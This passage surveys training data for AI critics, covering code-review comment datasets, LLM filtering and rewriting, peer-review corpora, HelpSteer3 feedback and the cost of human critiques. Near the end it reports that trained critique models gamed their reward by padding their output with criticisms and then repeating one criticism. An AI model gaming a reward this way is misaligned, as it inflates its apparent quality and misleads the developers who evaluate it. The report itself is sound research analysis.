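Li and colleagues had filtered the comments with hand-written rules and a small classifier, but many unhelpful ones remained. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) read 270 comments from the training set and judged 172 (64%) valid, meaning that the comment clearly asked for a specific improvement to the code. Most of the rest, which they called noisy, were vague or asked for an explanation without suggesting a change.

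In one test case, a programmer had added a line storing a product's old reference code in a variable named "$prev_ref". The table shows the human reviewer's comment and the comments from two versions of CodeReviewer, one trained on all the data and one on a cleaned subset.

| Written by | Comment | Information (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | "Please use camelCase instead of underscore_case" | – | – |
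| Model trained on all comments | "What is the purpose of this line?" | 1 | 1 |
| Model trained on cleaned comments | "Please rename `$prev_ref` to `$previousRef`." | 5 | 3 |

A reviewer who asks what a line of code is for could ask the same about almost any line in any program. The programmer can't tell from the question whether anything is wrong, and could answer it without changing the code. A request to rename a particular variable identifies both the problem and the fix, so the programmer can check it in seconds.

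A vague question, like the stock opening of a critique, is easy to imitate because it fits many cases. A model trained on many such questions can ask one about a code change it doesn't understand, with little risk of being wrong.

The questions can still be useful in a review. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a reviewer asked "Why do we have this flag?" about a line that switched on a setting. The code's author might have realised that the flag was unnecessary, or explained why it was needed. Either outcome helps the project, but the comment itself doesn't identify a flaw.

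Validity is partly a matter of judgment, even with a written definition. Two of the researchers labeled 50 comments independently and reached a kappa of 0.57, which rose to 0.83 after they discussed their disagreements. One of them then labeled most of the remaining 220 alone.

### Cleaning the comments automatically

Liu and colleagues next used language models to separate valid comments from noisy ones. The two models they chose for cleaning had very different trade-offs on the 270 labeled comments.

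| | Comments kept | Share of kept comments that are valid | Share of valid comments kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 270 | 64% | 100% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 194 | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 85% | 37% |

GPT-3.5 produced the cleaner set, but it discarded 109 of the 172 valid comments. It kept 39,625 of the 117,739 comments in the full training set. If its precision stayed the same, about 34,000 of those would be valid, compared with roughly 75,000 valid comments in the original data. The cleaning cost $50.

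Both models judged the comment alone, because adding the code generally made their judgments worse. Without the code, a model can recognise a comment that sounds specific but can't tell whether it is true. Consistent with this, the models often accepted questions that contained technical terms but suggested no improvement.

Training on the smaller sets raised CodeReviewer's BLEU score on the full test set from 5.73 to 6.04 with GPT-3.5's selection and to 5.97 with Llama 3's. Random samples of the same sizes gave 5.63, so the gain came from the choice of comments. On test comments that people had labeled valid, GPT-3.5's selection raised the score from 6.17 to 6.97, the 13% improvement in the paper's abstract.

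The human ratings are more informative than these small differences in word overlap. For 100 code changes, the average information score rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and relevance from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. But Liu and colleagues didn't rate whether the comments were correct, since that often requires knowledge of the whole project. They acknowledge that a model might combine pieces of the code into names that don't exist. The experiment shows that cleaning makes a critic more specific, but such a critic could also confidently state more hallucinated flaws.

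### Comments that depend on missing context

A later study, *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026), found even more unsuitable examples in the same training set. Two reviewers assessed whether a model that saw only the diff could be expected to write the comment in each of 383 sampled pairs. They concluded that it could not in 184 pairs (48%), with an inter-rater kappa of 0.758.

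| Problem | Pairs | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The comment suggests no action | 98 | A request for clarification, or a remark about the change |
| The comment needs information from outside the diff | 61 | A reference to code elsewhere in the file |
| The meaning is unclear | 25 | An incomplete or ambiguous remark |

The 61 pairs in the middle row account for most of the difference from earlier estimates. Without them, the share of unsuitable comments falls to 32%, close to the 36% that Liu and colleagues found. The two groups seem to agree fairly well about which comments are unhelpful in themselves. The 61 pairs, 16% of the sample, may be good comments whose basis is missing from the record.

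Review comments that depend on code outside the diff could be more harmful as training data than vague ones. For example, a reviewer might ask for a different function name because another file already uses the current one. The comment is correct and specific, but a model given only the diff cannot infer it. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that such examples teach a model to guess. A filter for clear, actionable comments will tend to keep these comments.

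Centellas-Claros and colleagues tried adding their categories to the filtering instructions, with little effect. They tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are both far behind current models. A newer model might separate the categories much better, but it still couldn't recover the missing context. The researchers recommend giving critics more of the project to read and letting them decline to comment when they don't have enough information.

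Experts who can see the context make better-informed labels, but fewer of them. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) uses 2,500 comments from OpenStack Nova, a large open-source project. Industry experts had sorted the comments by type after reading the code and the discussion. Even in this dataset, 672 comments had no associated code change, so the researchers had to exclude them.

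### Selecting by outcome and rewriting

A review comment can be judged by what happened after it instead of by its wording. *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) defines a desirable comment as one that leads to a later fix, and fine-tunes Llama models on close to 65,000 such comments from CodeReviewer's data. An advantage of this criterion is that the evidence comes from the programmer who had to act on the comment, not from an outside annotator. However, it favours problems that are quick to fix. A reviewer who correctly says that the whole design is wrong may get an argument, or a promise to deal with it later.

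In *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, Lin (2024) weighted each reviewer's comments in training by their record of writing and reviewing code.

In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) had a language model rewrite 176,613 comments from the CodeReviewer data. Llama 3.1 70B first classified the comments, assigning 80% to refactoring, which means improving the structure of code, and 19% to fixing bugs (a comment could have more than one type). A critic that imitates this data will therefore mostly learn to suggest tidier code. CriticGPT's training data, by contrast, consisted largely of programs with planted bugs.

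The same model then removed 5,895 comments as irrelevant and rewrote the other 170,718 to be clear, concise and polite. The resulting dataset, CuREV, reads much better than the original, but the rewriting seems to have changed what some reviewers said. One reviewer asked, with some swearing, whether a function should signal an invalid result with −1 or 0. In CuREV, the question became a recommendation to return 0, and in CuREV+, a later version of the dataset, it became a suggestion to return a more explicit value than either number.

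In CuREV, the share of comments that recommend an action rose from 62.6% to 90.2% after a model rewrote them, although its instructions were to preserve each comment's intent. The model probably turned many questions into recommendations. Where the reviewer hadn't decided what was wrong, the model had to decide, so some of the opinions in this "human" dataset are the model's.

The rewriting also made the comments sound alike. In CuREV, 74% of them begin with the word "consider". For CuREV+, Ben Sghaier and colleagues rewrote only the 77,824 comments that scored poorly for clarity, conciseness or civility, and gave the model a varied set of human comments as examples. The share beginning with "consider" fell to 6%.

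Ben Sghaier and colleagues then trained a code model on 15,000 comments from each version of the dataset and tested it on 5,000 more. BLEU was 7.71 for the original comments, 11.26 for CuREV and 11.05 for CuREV+. However, each model was scored against references from its own version. If most references start with "consider", a model gains points just by starting the same way, as they acknowledge. A fairer test would have had people judge whether all three models' criticisms of the same code were right.

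### How companies judge deployed reviewers

Companies that run automatic code reviewers can observe directly what programmers do with the comments. In their account of OpenAI's Codex reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether its training data included old human reviews. They do say that they trained it specifically to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments, and that they had people evaluate its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They compared versions of the reviewer by how often comments were wrong, how often comments identified a high-impact problem, and how many comments each pull request received.

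When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the rest of the project, it raised fewer false alarms and found more critical issues. This is consistent with Centellas-Claros and colleagues' argument that the diff alone is often not enough.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same system to score code during training and to review it once deployed. The automated check used in training can receive extra information about the task, while the deployed reviewer has to infer what the programmer intended. They also found that code changes followed 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests, but 46% of its comments on those written entirely by Codex.

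Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses a similar measure called the resolution rate. This is the share of reported bugs that an AI model judges the code's author to have fixed by the time the project accepted the change. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports a rate of 78% for Cursor's own reviewer on public projects and 31% to 63% for five competitors, including 45% for Codex. Cursor is comparing its own product with its rivals', so these figures need independent confirmation.

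Unresolved comments are not always false positives, although Zhao treats them that way. According to Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, programmers acted on 36% to 43% of Rovo Dev's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but less often on comments about design, which can require broader changes or more discussion. Training a reviewer to raise its resolution rate would therefore reward it for not commenting on design problems. The datasets that keep only comments followed by a fix are also biased against design comments.

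### Critics trained on conference reviews

Reviews of research papers are longer than code comments and typically discuss a whole paper's strengths and weaknesses. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) assembled the first large public collection for language research in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, with about 14,700 papers and 10,700 reviews. Around 85% of the reviews came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that at the time published reviews only for papers it had accepted. PeerRead therefore contains few reviews of rejected papers, which are likely to contain the most serious criticism.

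Kang and colleagues used the data for prediction, not for writing critiques. Their models predicted whether a conference would accept a paper, with up to 21% fewer errors than always guessing the more common outcome. The models also estimated reviewers' scores for qualities such as originality.

More conferences have since made their reviews public, including reviews of rejected papers, and language models can now read whole papers. Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences. On 400 test papers, its scores were closer to human reviewers' scores than those of much larger general-purpose models, which were too generous. This shows that a critic can learn how harsh reviewers are by imitating them. It is weaker evidence that the critic finds the right faults, because a model could give a paper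 the correct low score for a reason unrelated to the paper.

The human reviews contain mistakes. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied them in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, which introduced the ReviewCritique dataset. Experts in language processing went through reviews of papers in their field piece by piece, marked each deficient passage, and explained what was wrong with it. A reviewer might have misunderstood the method, asked for an experiment that was already in the paper, or made a criticism too vague to act on.

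ReviewCritique is a set of critiques of critiques. The experts read the submitted versions of the papers, so they could judge each criticism against the text that the reviewer had seen. The dataset also includes reviews written by language models, which had a larger share of deficient passages than the human ones. Leading models of the time did poorly when Du and colleagues asked them to find the deficient passages. Developers could use ReviewCritique to remove such passages from training data, or to train a model that checks other reviews.

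### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

Even careful reviewers disagree about papers, and NeurIPS has twice measured how much. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees that did not know each other's decisions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects | Total |
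|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 of the 166 papers, or 74%. But each committee rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, and kappa is only about 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would again have been different with other reviewers, even though the conference had grown much larger.

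Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores was subjective. If that half can't be predicted from the paper, even a perfect model could explain only the other half, so its predictions would have a correlation of at most √0.5, or about 0.71, with an individual reviewer's scores. Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels some of this noise, but their written criticisms can't be averaged in a comparable way.

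These experiments measured decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about the critiques. Two committees could find the same weak experiment in a paper but disagree about whether it mattered, and both sets of reviews would then be good training data. The results do show that acceptance is a poor test of whether a review's criticisms were right. A developer who kept only the reviews that matched the final decision would discard many reviews more or less at random.

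### Reviews linked to revisions and confirmed errors

An author's response is better evidence of whether a criticism was valid, just as a later fix is for code. *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) matches reviewers' comments to the edits that authors made in response. *Re²* (2025) is much larger, with 19,926 submissions, 70,668 reviews and 53,818 author replies. A reply can show that a criticism rested on a misunderstanding, although authors have an incentive to say so.

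*Re²* contains papers as originally submitted. Many earlier datasets paired reviews with later versions, in which the authors might already have fixed the problems. If a reviewer complains about a missing comparison and the authors add it, a model trained on the old review and the final paper learns to hallucinate a flaw that is no longer there.

Corrections and retractions provide stronger confirmation that an error is real. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collects 91 errors from 83 papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Newer models would probably do better. The 6.1% figure may also understate o3's precision, because a model gets no credit for reporting a real error that nobody had noticed.

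This collection is far too small to train a critic, but it includes errors that ordinary reviews are unlikely to describe. If a paper still contained an error after peer review, its reviewers probably didn't point it out.

### What reviewers leave out

Much of what a review leaves out is knowledge the reviewer shares with the author. A programmer can write "same here" and rely on a colleague to remember yesterday's discussion. Some of the most valuable checks also depend on this kind of knowledge, such as which name another service relies on. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives this as a reason for letting projects write down their own rules for OpenAI's reviewer, since often only a few people know them. Old review comments record these people's conclusions but seldom the rules behind them.

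Reviewers also have little reason to continue once they have reached a verdict. If the main proof in a paper is wrong, the reviewer can recommend rejection without checking the experiments. The worst papers may therefore have many flaws that no review mentions, and a model trained on these reviews may learn to stop after one serious objection. CodeReviewer omits even more criticism because it keeps only the earliest comment on each change. If the reviewer first corrected a variable name and then noticed a security hole, the dataset includes only the comment about the variable name.

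More recently, some reviewers have begun using language models to write their reviews. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models had substantially written or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. In late 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, had classed 21% of reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but if these figures are roughly right, a dataset of recent conference reviews will contain a large amount of model output.

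Model-written comments are also entering code review data. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, nearly as many as there are comments in CodeReviewer's training set. Comments posted under a bot's name are easy to remove, but when a person pastes a model's comment under their own name, nothing in the record distinguishes it from a human critique. Data from before these tools became common is therefore safer for developers who want human judgment.

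## HelpSteer3 and feedback from thousands of annotators, 2025

The chip company NVIDIA paid for new critiques instead of reusing old reviews, and did so on a much larger scale than OpenAI or Meta had. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected feedback from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. The feedback covers general questions, science, programming and requests in 13 languages other than English.

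Wang and colleagues wanted to improve a model's answers at the moment someone asks a question. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do this by thinking for longer, but developers usually train them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A wedding speech or a research proposal can't be checked that way. The team instead used one model to draft an answer, a "Feedback model" to criticise it, and an "Edit model" to revise it. The Feedback model is a critic trained to imitate the human feedback.

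### What the annotators wrote

The questions came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two public collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues had 17 models write new answers, two per question. The models ranged from Google's Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, to NVIDIA's own Nemotron, with 340 billion.

Three to five annotators reviewed each answer. Each wrote 2 to 10 sentences (50 to 250 words), always in English, and had to begin by saying that the response was "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. They could see both answers to a question before finalising their feedback, which was meant to discourage harsh remarks about minor problems. Annotators working on scientific and programming tasks needed qualifications such as a degree in the field or experience in software engineering. Annotators could search the internet but not use language models,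 and the two companies that recruited them took steps to enforce the ban.

Although the annotators came from many countries, most were in just a few. Of those giving feedback on general questions, 57% were in the United States and 17% in Britain. The programmers were more spread out, with 25% in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

| Subject | Answers with feedback | Average length of feedback, in characters | Edited answers |
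|---|---|---|---|
| General | 37,276 | 438 | 4,848 |
| Science and mathematics | 9,836 | 446 | 1,196 |
| Programming | 18,404 | 519 | 3,548 |
| Other languages | 16,126 | 339 | 4,869 |
| Total | 81,642 | 438 | 14,461 |

Each answer has up to three pieces of feedback after filtering, so the dataset contains up to 245,000 critiques, about seven times as many as OpenAI collected for its 2022 project. The critiques are fairly short, averaging about 73 words, or about 57 for questions in other languages, if a word is six characters. Many annotators therefore probably wrote little more than the minimum. Wang and colleagues suggest that the questions in other languages were simpler and gave annotators less to check.

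In one published example, a user typed only "Tourism marriage", and a model replied with eight points about destination weddings and a list of ten popular places. A condensed version of the feedback follows.

| Verdict | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Mostly helpful | The request is unclear, but the answer interprets it sensibly, with a definition, key aspects and destinations. |
| Mostly helpful | Some of the content is generic. The point about "unique experiences" is unnecessary. |
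| Perfectly helpful | The answer is clear and explains the topic fully. |

Only one of the three annotators suggested a change. The editor deleted the answer's point about unique experiences and changed nothing else.

### Keeping the annotators who agree

Wang and colleagues filtered the feedback by its opening verdict. For each answer, they kept the feedback from the three annotators whose verdicts were closest together. They dropped the answer if those three still differed widely, for example if one called it perfectly helpful and another slightly helpful.

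Suppose five annotators rate a response slightly, partially, mostly, perfectly and perfectly helpful. The filter keeps only the last three ratings, so a response that divided the annotators looks like a good one with a minor flaw. Wang and colleagues justify the filter by reporting that the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken, but an outlier may also come from the only annotator who noticed a real flaw.

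Filtering also makes agreement between annotators look higher than it was. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion dataset in which annotators compared the two answers to each question and justified their choice in 10 to 50 words. The paper reports a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. But the researchers calculated it after removing outliers and the most disputed comparisons in much the same way, and they give this filtering as one reason for the high figure.

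The recruiting company may also have affected the judgments in the companion dataset. Translated's annotators handled the non-English tasks, and Scale AI's handled the rest. Scale AI's annotators usually called one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often saw little difference. This could also be because one group had easier questions, so it isn't clear how much was due to the companies' training or instructions.

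### Why the Edit model copied its input

A separate group of annotators edited the answers using the filtered feedback. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, or not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite.

Many of the early edits ignored the feedback. One editor of the "Tourism marriage" answer also removed a point about the local economy and added advice on marrying legally at home, though no one had asked for either change. When the research team examined such disagreements, the feedback writers were right more often than the editors. Editors also had an incentive to overlook serious problems, because fixing them took more work.

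Editors wrote a summary of their changes, and a language model compared it with each piece of feedback. Wang and colleagues removed any feedback that the summary didn't address, so that the Edit model would learn to act on all the feedback it received. An average of 2.3 pieces of feedback remained per edit.

Both models were trained by supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The Edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear problems. Every human edit in its training data had changed the answer.

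The researchers attribute this to the training loss, which counts every token even though human editors leave most tokens unchanged. If an editor changes 20 tokens in a 400-token answer, a model that always predicts the original text is right on about 95% of tokens. The few tokens that depend on the feedback contribute little to the loss, although they are the ones the model is meant to learn.

To correct this, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 3,274 answers that each had a good edit and one that ignored the feedback. The reward model learned to score the good edit above both the bad one and an unchanged copy of the answer. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the Edit model wrote four versions of each revision and learned to favour those with higher scores. After this stage, the Edit model no longer returned answers unchanged.

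### How much the feedback helped

The Feedback model writes ten critiques of an answer. The system discards any that begin by calling the answer perfectly helpful, picks up to three of the rest at random and gives them to the Edit model, which revises the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks, all with GPT-4 models as judges. Arena Hard has 500 difficult questions, more than half of them about programming, and the score reflects how often the judge prefers an answer to one from an older GPT-4. AlpacaEval has 805 simpler requests and corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. MT Bench grades answers from 1 to 10. All the drafts in the table come from Nemotron 70B, a version of Llama that NVIDIA trained further. "Prompted" means the same model did the job without special training.

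| Feedback | Editing | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 | 8.98 |
| Trained | Trained, with reinforcement learning | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 | 9.16 |
| Trained | Trained, imitation only | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 | 9.12 |
| None | Trained, imitation only | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 | 9.14 |
| Prompted | Prompted | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 | 9.11 |
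| Trained | Prompted | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 | 8.94 |

On Arena Hard, the trained models raised the score from 85.0 to 87.0. An Edit model trained without feedback scored 84.5, while the comparable model with feedback scored 86.4. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. If the scores are independent, each difference is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. But because the systems answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might have given a clearer result.

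On AlpacaEval, by contrast, the full system had the lowest score of the five systems that revised their drafts, and the editor that saw no feedback had the highest. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with hard questions but not easy ones. This is plausible, since a model needs little help to explain how the US states got their names. But the two benchmarks also differ in subject, and feedback may be more useful for code. Length doesn't explain the results on Arena Hard, because the answers revised without feedback were longer than those the comparable editor revised with feedback, yet scored lower.

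The last two rows are the best evidence about the critic, since only the source of the feedback differs between them. When the trained critic's feedback replaced the prompted feedback, the Arena Hard score rose from 84.6 to 85.4, well within the margin of error, and the MT Bench score fell from 9.11 to 8.94. Replacing the prompted editor with the trained one then raised the Arena Hard score to 87.0, so more of the improvement came from the editor than from the critic. Wang and colleagues didn't test the trained editor with prompted feedback, which was several times longer than anything the editor had seen in training.

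Weaker drafts improved much more. Scores for the ordinary Llama 3.3 rose from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard. Because the critic and the editor both started from this model, the gain can't have come from a better base model. Scores for Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, rose from 47.5 to 76.2, but a larger model rewrote its drafts.

The size of the critic and editor also mattered. Versions with 8 billion parameters, trained by imitation on the same data, lowered Nemotron's score on Arena Hard from 85.0 to 83.9. They also lowered the score of a model their own size from 18.3 to 15.8, while the 70B versions raised that model's score from 18.3 to 34.0.

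### More drafts and a small human check

Wang and colleagues got larger gains by generating more drafts, critiques and revisions. In their best configuration, Nemotron wrote eight drafts, the Edit model revised each one using 16 critiques, and a reward model picked the best revision. This scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Writing 16 drafts and picking the best with the same reward model, without any feedback, took about as much computation and scored 88.5. Using a newer model to pick the best revision raised the score from 91.0 to 92.7, slightly above DeepSeek R1's 92.3 and further above OpenAI o1-preview's 90.4, which were strong results in March 2025.

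They also had in-house annotators compare this best configuration with a single answer from Nemotron on 50 general questions, with three annotators per question. They excluded six questions because at least one annotator considered both answers invalid.

| Judgment of the system's answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Much better | 1 |
| Better | 2 |
| Slightly better | 13 |
| About the same | 21 |
| Slightly worse | 6 |
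| Worse | 1 |

The system did better on 16 of the 44 remaining questions and worse on 7. If the system and Nemotron were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. The check also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the system chose among eight revised drafts while Nemotron had only one attempt. The annotators mostly cited accuracy, coherence and conciseness as their reasons.

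Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on about 22,000 of the system's answers raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8, with no critic or editor used during the test. Part of this gain probably came from imitating Nemotron, the stronger model that had written the drafts.

### Two usable critiques in ten

Wang and colleagues read the Feedback model's output and found that many critiques described an answer's quality without suggesting improvements. They estimate that only about two in ten critiques contained usable criticism. The Edit model therefore often received fewer than three suggestions, even when it received three critiques.

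They responded by generating more critiques and ranking them by how many of five words they contained: "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but". They estimated that 64 critiques gave 16 usable ones. Increasing the usable critiques from 2 to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. But counting words is a crude test. One published critique says of a literature review that "Minor redundancies exist, but the overall quality" makes it valuable. An editor wouldn't know from this what to remove, even though it contains "but".

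The annotation format probably accounts for some of this. OpenAI's labelers had to name a specific problem in each critique and wrote nothing about a summary they considered perfect. NVIDIA's annotators had to write at least 50 words about every answer, even those they liked. They also had to give an overall verdict first, and a sentence beginning "The response is mostly helpful" leads naturally into an explanation of why it is helpful. A model trained on such feedback learns to include praise as a normal part of the task. One advantage of NVIDIA's format is that annotators stated explicitly when an answer was perfect, whereas with OpenAI's this had to be inferred from a missing critique.

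A later project from the same group lets us estimate how much of the human feedback was positive. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to break the feedback into criteria that an answer either meets or fails, such as accuracy or readability. Excluding unclear cases, the answers met 64.6% of the criteria and failed 35.4%. The model extracted about 1.2 million criteria, roughly five per critique, so an average critique seems to have mentioned between one and two failures.

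The human feedback therefore contained a fair amount of criticism, although much of it may have been about the worst answers. A failed criterion can also be too vague to act on. Even so, the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Feedback model was reviewing drafts by Nemotron 70B. These probably had fewer obvious flaws than the answers in the Feedback model's training data, some of which came from very small models. Imitation may also have made the problem worse, since stock praise like "clear and well structured" is as easy to copy as the vague questions in code reviews.

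More criticism isn't necessarily better. The prompted Nemotron model wrote much longer feedback with many complaints, and its revisions didn't improve on the original drafts in Arena Hard. In one published example, one of its complaints was that a literature review cited fictional studies, which is a serious flaw. The trained critic's published comments on a review of the same topic contained praise for the citation format and suggestions to shorten the review, say more about the challenges and cite more relevant references. The two models may have been given different drafts, so the example doesn't show that the trained critic missed the flaw.

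Because the verdict comes first, a developer could start the feedback with "The response is partially helpful" and let the model continue, which should produce more criticism. As with OpenAI's critiqueability label, this would also produce criticism of answers that don't deserve it. Wang and colleagues mention steering the output as a possible improvement but didn't test it.

### Critics built on HelpSteer3

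Later projects have mostly used the human critiques to check a model's judgments rather than as text to imitate. *RLBFF* used a model to extract criteria from the critiques, then trained reward models on them. The extraction model had to quote the feedback that supported each criterion, which reduced the number of criteria it made up. *RLBFF* also removed "helpfulness" as a criterion, because every critique had to mention it in the opening sentence.

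They then kept a criterion only if all three annotators had mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000 of the 1.2 million. So three people who gave similar verdicts seldom gave closely matching reasons, at least by this strict automatic test. Volunteers compared 126 of the extracted criteria with the original feedback, and the majority considered 88.9% of them faithful. Reward models trained on the criteria could outperform ones trained on preferences between the same answers, but they only judge whether an answer meets a given criterion and don't explain what is wrong with it.

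Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba kept the written critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using them to train models that criticise two answers and pick the better one. A wrong pick scored 0 and a correct pick scored 1, plus a bonus if the model's main arguments matched those in the human critique with an F1 above 0.5. The paper cites the companion preference dataset, so the human critiques were probably the justifications of 10 to 50 words rather than the longer feedback.

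A small test on 49 hand-labeled examples shows how a human critique helps in evaluating a model's critique. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it judged directly whether the model's critique was correct, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those in the human critique. The human critique served as an answer key, much as the contractors' descriptions of planted bugs did for CriticGPT.

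The bonus improved the accuracy of the picks across seven benchmarks. The published averages are 61.6% without it and 64.8% with it, but the seven scores for the model trained with the bonus average only 63.4%, so the gain was probably about two points rather than three. The critiques also became more specific, using 4,436 different verbs and adjectives, compared with 1,633 without the bonus. Words like "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. Rewarding agreement with human criticism may therefore reduce the generic praise that NVIDIA's Feedback model had learned.

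The models also exploited the reward. They listed as many criticisms as possible when it measured only recall, and eventually began repeating the same criticism when it measured F1. The repetition continued until the researchers told the scoring model to check for it.

The most recent of these projects is the checklist method of Li and colleagues, which worked much better than imitating the same critiques. They also varied the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. Both the picks and the critiques improved as the number grew, and even 3,000 critiques helped. With Gemma3-12B, 17% of correct picks came with a critique that shared no more than half of its main arguments with the human one, compared with 26% without the reward for covering the checklist.

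## What a human-written critique costs

The price of a critique depends on how many people examine each answer, how long they take and what they earn. It also depends on how much of their work the developer can use. Suppose k annotators each spend t hours on an answer and earn w dollars an hour. A share f of the answers has a flaw that someone can name, and a share r of those gets through the quality filters. The developer then pays for 1/(f·r) reviewed answers to get one with a usable critique:

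Cost per answer with a usable critique = k·t·w / (f·r)

Suppose three annotators, the minimum in HelpSteer3, each spend 50 minutes on an answer, the median time that McAleese and colleagues' contractors needed to review a program. At an illustrative $50 an hour, each answer costs 3 × 50/60 × $50 = $125. If half the answers have a flaw that annotators can name and 80% of those survive filtering, each usable answer costs $125 / (0.5 × 0.8), or about $310. That is about $104 per critique if all three critiques are usable. A dataset of 7,300 usable answers, roughly the number of tampered programs in CriticGPT's training data, would cost about $2.3 million.

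The formula assigns the whole cost to the flawed answers, which slightly overstates the waste because good answers are also useful as training data. But f counts only flaws that annotators notice. If each annotator has a 27% chance of finding a hidden flaw, as OpenAI's unaided labelers did, there is a 61% chance that at least one of three working independently will find it (1 − 0.73³). If half the answers had flaws that hard to see, f would be about 0.3 and the cost about $510.

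### Planting flaws to save on searching

Tampering raises f to nearly 1, because every edited answer has at least one known flaw. In return, someone has to plant it. If that takes s hours and k annotators still review the result, the cost becomes (k·t + s)·w / r. Tampering is cheaper whenever

s < k·t·(1/f − 1)

In the example, planting a bug is worthwhile if it takes less than 150 minutes. If it takes half an hour, the cost falls from about $310 to $188. But if 90% of the answers already had flaws, planting would have to take less than 17 minutes.

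The saving is larger if the person who planted the bug also writes the critique, as CriticGPT's contractors did, because nobody has to search for the bug. Half an hour's work at $50 an hour then costs about $31 per usable critique, excluding the later ranking of model critiques.

Planting bugs becomes more expensive as critics improve, because a bug is accepted only if the critic sometimes misses it. If the critic caught a contractor's bugs 90% of the time, only 27% of them would meet CriticGPT's requirement that the critic miss a bug at least once in three tries. If that requirement were strictly enforced, a contractor would have to write nearly four bugs for each one accepted, raising the $31 cost to about $115.

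### Times and prices for the main datasets

The table puts the known figures side by side. "Unclear" means that no figure is established.

| Dataset | Working time | Pay or price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's topic-based summaries | 6.3 minutes per summary, in an early trial | Hourly pay, rate unclear |
| DeFacto | 6 to 10 minutes per summary, inferred from pay | $1.20 to $2.00 per summary |
| Scheurer and colleagues' summary feedback | Unclear | $40,000 in total, including human evaluations |
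| Shepherd, paid part | Unclear | $8 per example |
| CriticGPT, reviews without a known bug | About 50 minutes per program | Unclear |
| CriticGPT, planted bugs | Unclear | Unclear |
| HelpSteer3 | Unclear | Unclear |

The costs of the two largest recent projects are the hardest to estimate, because McAleese and colleagues don't report an hourly rate, and Wang and colleagues don't report how long the work on HelpSteer3 took or what it paid.

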